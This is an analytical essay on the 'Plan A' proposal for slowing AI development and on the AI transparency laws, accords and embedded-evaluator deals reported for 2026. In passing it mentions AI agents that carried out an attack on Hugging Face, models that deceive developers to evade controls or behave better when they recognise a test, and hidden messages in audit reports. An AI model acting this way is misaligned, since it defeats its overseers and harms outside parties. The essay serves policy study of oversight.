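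Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, titled his critique "Selective Optimism". According to Mowshowitz, Ngo considers Plan A an optimistic forecast and objects that readers can't easily tell which parts they should aim for and which the authors included for realism. Ngo would also prefer a slower handover to AIs, as would the authors. He recommended removing the dates so that people would argue about the details instead of the year 2040.

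The critic who asked for a decision procedure also could not tell whether the authors predict that democracies will have real influence in the Consortium or only hope so. The answer affects how safe the plan is, because it relies on democratic members to make the Consortium less oppressive.

Tom Davidson criticizes the plan because chips would pile up during the slowdown and speed up any later race. The extra chips would also make bad judgement by regulators more dangerous. If they wrongly approved a model in 2035, it would have far more hardware to exploit than it would today.

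Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario can't stress-test a policy while assuming the political transformation the policy depends on. He points to the scenario's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is a little over 6 percent a year, and a deal that began in 2029 would have about an even chance of lasting until 2040.

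*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* expresses regret that the plan did not separate description from recommendation more clearly. This was part of the reason for writing a supplement on the plan's assumptions. The response still calls scenarios the worst way to recommend AI policy "except for all the other ways", because most policy papers avoid making real claims about the future. It compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy invasion, which events quickly overtook but which were necessary to coordinate the landings.

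This is a good defence of writing a detailed plan, but it gives no reason to expect officials to be as competent as the plan needs them to be. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, comes closer to answering that point in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes. He says Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, because verification and very strong transparency accomplish a lot by themselves. That is more plausible for some failures than for others. The regime would probably recover if inspectors missed a few chips or a company published its logs late, but if regulators approved a model that was deceiving them, they might not get a second attempt.

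The authors expect better judgement in the 2030s because they imagine that today's AI forecasting tools will grow into a large ecosystem of advisers, which voters, politicians and journalists will use to predict the effects of policies. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this their "excuse" for the political will that the scenario needs. For example, a senator who opposed the citizens' dividend might change her mind if forecasters with excellent records all predicted mass poverty without it.

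The advisers would arrive too late for the most important decision, because the president has to propose the deal in 2029. They would also be AIs, and nobody would have solved alignment yet. An AI forecaster can build a record on questions that resolve within months, such as next quarter's unemployment rate. That record would be little evidence of whether its advice on a safety case was honest, which might not become clear until it was too late to act.

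### Central planning

Séb Krier dislikes the very idea of such a plan. In the passages that the authors' response quotes, he contrasts it with an ordinary government strategy, which leaves plenty of options open. He thinks a step-by-step plan may be fine for a very narrow question, but says that for something as broad as AI and the economy, it ends up looking like "the worst versions of dirigiste central planning", in which the state directs economic life. He says a small elite would decide which research to allow, limit the world's computing and robots, and create scarcity from which the state would profit. He prefers trial and error, with precautions for a few narrow risks such as biosecurity.

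The authors reply that they propose no central planner. Private companies would try different approaches to alignment, and regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research. They also argue that Plan A allows more trial and error, because it would give people about ten more years to try out alignment strategies, while a race would leave them a few months at most. Krier points out that the world would know much less about AI if developers had stopped at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. The authors agree, and say this is why they would pause only after scaling up to roughly the most capable AIs that people can control.

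The plan proposes cap and trade for several of its limits, and describes it as perhaps the most libertarian way to regulate. The government fixes a total and issues permits, which companies can buy and sell. Under a cap on robots, a hospital that badly needed ten more could buy permits from a carmaker that had found a cheaper way to work, so no official would have to decide which of them deserved the robots.

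Officials would still have to choose the total. If they set it at 10 million robots when 50 million would have been safe, trading would move the robots to their most valuable uses but would not produce the missing 40 million. The authors also concede that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to organise as a market. Regulators would have to judge new methods one at a time, and Krier's description fits this case best. One author grants that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, which is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to do the job badly.

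A reader of the exchange thought both sides had a point about flexibility. Compulsory transparency might give policymakers more room to adjust later, but it would also be a very big change to make at the start.

Krier's deeper worry is that Plan A would give governments the tools for repression. He argues that the machinery of the state has enabled past horrors more often than commerce has. In his view, the monitoring would detect governments or companies that broke the deal but would do little to stop officials from misusing their powers. In an earlier paper, *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also take the opposite danger seriously. They argue that AGI could strengthen state surveillance and control until the state becomes despotic, or could empower private actors until the state loses its legitimacy.

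The authors answer that the American government already has most of the power Krier fears. The president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence, or destroy its revenue with export controls. They add that the government can already see inside data centres if it wants to. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see the same things. If a president blocked one company's model, for instance, outsiders could check whether it was more dangerous than its competitors' models.

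Another reader objected that using these powers today uses up a great deal of a president's political capital, and that the government might lose in court. An official who has to win a court case before inspecting a data centre will rarely inspect one, and the company will know about it when she does. She would need no special reason for an inspection if inspections were routine.

### Acting in time

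Plan A requires a government to act before the disaster it is trying to prevent. Dean Ball, the former White House staffer who proposed transparency measures with Kokotajlo in 2024, told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. That is reasonable when a problem leaves time for correction, but Lifland estimates that a race would take only about a year to get from automated programming to an AI capable of seizing control.

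Ordinary legislation is much slower than that. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. A government that needed as long to prepare Plan A would have had to start in 2024 to be ready in 2029.

Mowshowitz cites Covid as an example of how quickly this can change. Governments closed most businesses and handed out trillions of dollars, which would have seemed impossible a few months before. But he says he did not foresee that the lockdowns would settle into a lasting equilibrium in which governments neither solved the problem nor gave up. An emergency can make governments act quickly without making them good at judging when a measure has stopped working, which they would have to do for years under Plan A.

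Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about AI agree in advance on a list of trigger events, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. They would promise to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of these events happened by a certain date. Both sides could sign, since sceptics would expect none of the events and those worried about AI would expect several. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since people have already crossed many lines they once considered obvious red lines.

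The triggers Buterin gives as examples might also come too late, because an AI could become dangerous before it put a quarter of the workforce out of work. Published research would allow earlier triggers. For example, governments could agree to negotiate a limit once AIs completed half of a fixed set of research projects without help. Anyone could check the result, though companies would have a reason to avoid running the test.

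### What governments could read

Ramez Naam, a technology writer whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, says Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and prohibit unreasonable searches. He accepts that the authors want to prevent authoritarianism but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He favours more modest measures, including outside audits, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control.

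The critic in the exchange with the AI Futures Project explains the surveillance objection in more detail. Under Plan A, nearly all AI would run in data centres with monitoring hardware that could give governments access to readable text. People would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so access to AI conversations would mean access to almost everything. He asks readers to imagine a government with physical access to every file on their computers.

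Plan A allows limited privacy. According to the critic, it caps worldwide computing at 100,000 H100 equivalents with zero data retention, 100 million with "probabilistic" zero data retention, and 100 billion with neither. "Probabilistic" presumably means that operators keep a random sample of conversations. If the world used all three allowances in full, 99.9 percent of the computing would have no such protection, about 0.1 percent would have partial protection, and about one part in a million would have full protection.

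These are ceilings, so the shares would depend on how much computing the world had.

| Computing used to run finished models (H100 equivalents) | Most that could have zero retention | Most that could have partial retention | Least that would have neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 billion | 0.001% | 1% | 99% |
| 100.1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

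The first row roughly matches the scenario in early 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents and roughly half of them do research. At that point, the ceilings would allow some protection for nearly all use. As computing grew, the protected share would shrink while people came to depend on AI for more of their lives.

A small share of computing could still cover a lot of conversation, because robots and research agents would use most of the rest. There would be one fully private H100 for every 80,000 people on Earth. If each chip ran a small model at 2,000 tokens a second, everyone could have about 1,600 words of private answers a day. That is enough to ask about a medical problem, but a lawyer who wanted an AI to read a client's files would soon run out, and she would have to use a less capable model than the best available.

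Partial retention protects occasional users much better than regular ones. If operators kept one conversation in a hundred at random, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have a 99 percent chance of having at least one kept. A journalist could not know whether a conversation about a confidential source was among those kept.

### Whether governments would keep the safeguards

The critic's main complaint is that governments could drop the privacy rules without disturbing the rest of the deal, and he calls privacy under Plan A "a hope, which is not a plan". The threat to destroy computing protects the United States and China from each other, but no comparable threat protects citizens if both governments decide to keep everyone's data.

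Another participant argued that this problem affects every plan short of Plan S. Any plan that spreads power has a version that is identical except that the people running it keep the power. Governments able to carry out the first version could choose the second, and it would be in their interest to do so. Voters might prevent this if they followed the issue closely, but he was very pessimistic about that.

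One author replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than a single global dictator. He expects surveillance to be worse under Plans B, C or D than under Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how governments used it. He thinks only Plan S has a serious claim to being less frightening on this point. He added that Plan A would still work acceptably with a much larger share of computing under zero data retention.

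If the ceilings could be much higher, as that last concession suggests, the low ones are hard to justify. The comparison with other plans is less reassuring to people who doubt that superintelligence is near, because for them the alternative is roughly today's level of privacy. The American government can already compel companies to hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing. One participant pointed out that it would have to lie to a company to get the rest of the conversations, whereas Plan A would give it access through the hardware.

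Buterin makes a distinction between kinds of control that is missing from this argument. Mutually assured compute destruction would let a few governments shut down everyone's AI, including their own. He considers this much better than a system in which they could cut off people they disliked while exempting themselves. But the power to read conversations is selective, because an official can choose to search an opponent's files and not a friend's.

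Competition might provide some protection. A participant who defended Plan A expected companies to compete on privacy, because the ceiling would stop them from competing much on capability. European governments would want to process state secrets without their neighbours spying on them, so they might set up audits involving several countries, and ordinary customers could then use the same services. The critic doubted that any large power valued privacy enough to offer this to foreigners. He put more trust in small companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, though Plan A's ban would eventually leave them with outdated models. He compared these companies to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, because its users don't stand out as suspicious. But he admitted that such models were fairly unlikely to remain legal on any path.

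Total research transparency would do little to stop officials from reading customers' private conversations. A government that ordered a propaganda model would risk exposure, because the public record would show how the company trained it. But the training code would not show that an official had read a dissident's conversations. The plan could also require a public record of each time an official opened a customer's conversation, with the customer's name removed. Outsiders could then at least see how often this happened, and a court could demand the reasons.

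The US government's collection of phone records shows why an internal safeguard may not be enough. From 2006, a secret court approved orders under which the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from an illegal leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The programme had judges, rules and congressional oversight throughout, but the people whose records the agency held had no way to object before the leak because they didn't know about it.

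### Regulators in 2026

The agencies that would have to do this work are small, and most of them depend on the companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, unusually many for a government body of this kind. It tests frontier models, but Parliament has not given it the power to demand access to them. In 2025 the Trump administration replaced an earlier safety institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose role is to test models under voluntary agreements with companies.

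The European Union's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, whose work also covered matters such as industrial policy. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to hand over information and give access for evaluations. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading answers can also be fined. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

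A binding request would remove some of the problems METR had in its May exercise, because the regulator could choose the questions and a company could not decline to answer. But the request would not help the regulator understand the reply. One person would need about 160 years to read the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. All 125 people in the AI Office would need more than fifteen months to read them, even if they did nothing else.

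Governments have built much larger technical regulators for other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff in 2024 and oversaw 94 power reactors, along with other uses of nuclear material. It stations inspectors permanently at the plants, much as Plan A would keep auditors on its campuses. But it inherited experienced staff from an agency that had managed nuclear technology since the 1940s, and reactor designs change slowly. An AI regulator would have to hire from companies that pay far more than governments, and part of what its staff knew would be out of date within a year.

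In 2026 the US government used export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model, which showed that it can act quickly. The episode gives less reason to trust the government's judgement, because, as the AI Futures Project complains, outsiders cannot see how it makes such decisions. A company that thought officials had singled it out unfairly would have had little public evidence to prove it.

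Donald Trump's vow in September never to "stifle" AI suggests that his administration is unlikely to seek the powers Plan A needs. In the scenario, his successor makes the offer to China after taking office in January 2029, but preparations have to begin earlier, including those for the monitoring equipment and the people to operate it. If the next administration began hiring only after signing the deal, its inspectors would have to learn the job during the halt of about six months before large training runs resumed.

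## Narrower disclosure regimes and what exists in 2026

Inexperienced auditors would get some help under total research transparency, because outsiders could read the same evidence. The AI Futures Project also describes three narrower regimes: filtered transparency, algorithmic security and a shutdown. The first two would let fewer people see the research and so depend more on the auditors, while a shutdown would leave much less research to audit.

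### Filtered transparency

Under filtered transparency, researchers and computers share a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors, who have enough access to check compliance with the deal and judge safety. Any information may enter the site. Finished model weights may leave for the inference datacenters, the auditors may send out reports, and people may go home.

Auditors would write reports on the newest models' capabilities and the safety-relevant features of their design, and both governments would have to approve each report before its release. The public would learn only what the governments left in. The regime could range from close to total research transparency, if they removed almost nothing, to something like algorithmic security, if they removed almost everything. A treaty that promised filtered transparency would therefore leave the degree of openness largely undecided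 until it specified who could remove passages and on what grounds.

Joint approval gives each government a veto. If two governments each struck out 30 percent of passages independently, 49 percent would survive. In practice their choices would overlap more than that, so more would survive, but both would strike out passages that embarrassed governments in general. For example, a passage on how officials had pressed companies to change their models' answers might bother both Washington and Beijing.

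Safety cases would also have a smaller audience. Auditors could find out if a company had tested its monitoring software on flattering examples, but an outside professor could only ask the company and hope it answered in its next report.

### Algorithmic security

Algorithmic security is meant to let research continue without its methods reaching a covert project. Researchers and auditors would have to stay on site because people can memorise methods. Even redacted reports would stop, because people can hide messages in them, and only finished weights would leave the site.

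The confinement would have to last as long as the methods were worth stealing. If a researcher learned in 2030 how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power, she could not go home in 2032 if a covert project could still use the idea. Few scientists would agree to this, and a government that forced them to stay would be imprisoning people who had done nothing wrong.

The auditors could not explain themselves to anyone outside, which is why the AI Futures Project says the regime involves something like "handing off trust" to them. They would still need a way to raise an alarm. A daily yes-or-no signal would carry only 365 bits a year, far too little to describe a useful algorithm. But a president who received a "no" would have to decide whether to threaten the other side's data centres without knowing whether the auditors had found a rogue AI or disliked the design of a test.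 Auditors who lived for years among the people they were checking might also come to share their views, and nobody outside could tell.

### What inspectors would check during a halt

The AI Futures Project expects a shutdown to need little disclosure. Governments would declare their chips and admit inspectors, who would not need to read anyone's algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require more disclosure because it would leave smaller training runs legal.

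The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs below 10²² are unrestricted. Between the two limits, developers must report a run in advance and let inspectors see all the code and data. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.

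Clusters of more than 16 H100 chips would have to move to declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to complete a run at the banned size.

These limits would soon become ineffective if methods kept improving. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run at the lower limit would match what a run at the upper limit can achieve today. The draft therefore restricts research on frontier methods too.

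Inspectors would have to check people as well as machines. MIRI's researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier methods, and propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. An unfamiliar technique in the code of a medium-sized training run would also suggest that someone had done forbidden work. The MIRI group accepts that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but thinks the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism.

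The draft also has the kind of decision procedure that critics say Plan A lacks. Either inspector can refuse a medium-sized run, and the rules can be relaxed only if the members of the governing council agree. Deadlock therefore keeps the halt in place, whereas under Plan A a disputed method stays in use until someone negotiates its removal.

| | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security | Shutdown, in MIRI's draft |
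|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the research | Everyone, except for weights, much of the data and a few other secrets | Researchers and auditors on site; the public gets redacted reports | Only people confined to the site | Inspectors see the code and data of medium-sized runs |
| What leaks | Most new methods | Perhaps half, mostly in people's heads | Few, if the site stays sealed | Few new methods, unless someone breaks the research rules |
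| Does large-scale training continue? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can check a safety case | Anyone with the skills and money | Insiders, and outsiders as far as the reports allow | Insiders only | Nobody needs one for a new frontier model |
| What it demands of governments | Overruling companies on trade secrets and letting rivals read the research | Skilled auditors and agreement on redactions | Confining researchers and trusting auditors who can't give reasons | Finding nearly all large clusters, policing research and keeping the halt going |

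### Whether Plan A needs total transparency

Thomas Larsen, Plan A's lead author, considers total research transparency the best option, and viable if enough people push for it, but "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A". He was replying to a reader who was mostly convinced by the plan but thought companies and states had too much to lose from total transparency. The reader suggested publishing some research and releasing some weights to universities instead, and Larsen said this kind of filtered transparency would be easier to achieve. Planned Obsolescence calls total transparency the plan's "beating heart", because it is how the countries would work out which practices to ban.

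These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Larsen argues that the deal can work without full publication, while the essay is about how the deal's members would choose good rules.

The deal requires each government to know how the other uses its chips, and auditors can establish this. Filtered transparency would also keep the weights guarded and preserve the cap on capability, the threat to destroy data centres and the public's access to finished models. Lifland's safety estimates rise mainly with the length of the takeoff, so much of Plan A's estimated advantage over a race should remain, provided regulators don't approve something dangerous.

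The ceiling would still let laggards catch up, but more slowly. Companies would again have a reason to investigate neuralese. Secret loyalties would be harder to plant than they are today, but users would have to trust the auditors to find them.

The largest loss would be the public's ability to check the governments. In the continual-learning dispute, American auditors would still notice the Chinese company's results, and the two presidents would still bargain. An Indian company or an independent risk assessor would hear about the results only if both governments approved the report. The two governments could agree to allow a dangerous method and keep the evidence to themselves.

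Plan A would therefore survive as an arms-control agreement between two governments, but it would protect much less against bad decisions by those governments. That loss is serious by Plan A's own ranking, which puts bad regulation above covert projects as a danger. Planned Obsolescence describes METR's work on outside audits as a prototype of the transparency for a "Plan A- or B+".

### What the law requires

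California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the threshold at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets but must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits.

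SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries. A company could use a new model for its own research and finish much of that research before the office learned of any danger.

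New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315, which lawmakers passed in 2026, adds outside audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that these audits test whether a company follows its own safety framework. If the company promises in its framework to monitor AI agents inside the company, an auditor can check that the monitors were running, but the company can pass even if the monitors would miss most attacks.

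The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each such model, normally before release. With some exceptions, they must also have outside evaluators test the model. They publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Act separately requires a public summary of the content used for training.

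The rules also set deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Even if all these deadlines had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would not have had to disclose its role any sooner. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were responsible and told the public the next day. New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the EU's 25 July and California's 4 August. The harmful delay was the week between the height of the attack and OpenAI's discovery, and a deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten it.

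The attack might not even have qualified as a reportable incident under California's law. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The closest alternative covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the agents' behaviour fits this category.

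California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that number is right, the public has seen few details of most of the incidents, and many may come out only through the lawsuit.

### Federal proposals

The most ambitious federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would get a $100 million annual budget. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether the company followed them, and would recommend changes.

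The draft did not require companies to follow this advice. A Trahan aide told Transformer that the introduced version would require companies to do what the auditors considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Auditors would then have more power than under any state law described here, but they would still have no duty to show the public the research.

The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Supporters of SB 53 would have to decide whether stronger audits were worth giving up the states' ability to tighten their own rules. They may never face that choice, because House Democrats signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

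In the same week, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models and early access to those with advanced cyber abilities. Dave Kasten, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, thought its 30-day review period was a reasonable compromise, but asked what the government would learn about models used inside companies. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it.

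### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure any problems get fixed.

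Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a team to read its training code while another asked a consultant to confirm that it had the right procedures, and both could say they had kept the promise. None of the four layers sends the auditor's findings to the public or to a foreign government, so the accord falls well short of filtered transparency even if every signatory honours it.

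### Evaluators inside the companies

Until September, outside evaluators mostly worked remotely. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model remotely, read its raw chain of thought and use a version with fewer safeguards. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what it published about the test.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model just before release comes too late for some dangers. It says a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company developing it long before then. The danger also depends on that company's monitors and procedures, which testers can't judge from the model alone, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

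On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

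Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, raised doubts about independence because the consulting firm already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which also agreed to pay it directly for the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, goes much further. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. For example, SecureBio,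 a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow task and needs approval to publish.

METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The architecture matters because it determines whether a model can reason in neuralese. METR's May report relied on the companies' word that their models did not use architectures that allow this, and six people inside Anthropic may still be unable to confirm it directly.

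Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This is essentially the argument for filtered transparency, except that a company rather than two governments decides what to withhold.

OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, embedded evaluators would lose a good source of evidence.

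On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will examine gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

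The access can include source code, training data and unreleased models, but OpenAI sets many of the limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo to protect its intellectual property and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI and its assessors themselves announced the terms that the article criticises.

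In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four organisations credible and welcomes their work, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. Under the Apollo publication rules he quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that her team had ignored an alarm and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal but might have to leave out her claim.

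### The remaining distance

The table compares each measure with filtered transparency, the weakest regime that, according to the scenario, would still let the public learn much about continuing research.

| Measure | Who sees more than the public | What they see | Main gap from filtered transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials | Incident reports and, in California, summaries of internal risks | Companies write the accounts, and no auditor works on site |
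| SB 315 | Outside auditors | Whether a company follows its own framework | The company sets the standard |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and outside evaluators | Safety frameworks, model reports and test results | No permanent access to research in progress |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed auditors | Whether precautions are adequate | It is only a draft |
| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses | Whether its controls work | No common standard, and no legal force |
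| OpenAI's agreements | Four organisations | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI sets much of the scope |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR employees | Nearly what internal risk assessors see | No access to architecture, and no law requires it to continue |

Anthropic's agreement comes closest to filtered transparency. It improves on the scenario's version by giving METR the right to challenge redactions in public. But METR cannot stop a training run, and it has this access at only one company. Filtered transparency would require laws that make every frontier company admit auditors and show them the architecture. The United States and China would also have to admit each other's auditors, which none of these measures provides for.

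Total research transparency is much further away. Under the laws of 2026, the public mostly gets documents that companies have written about their own work. Even METR's staff at Anthropic can share only their findings and whatever evidence is left after redaction, so a reader who doubts a conclusion cannot rerun the test.
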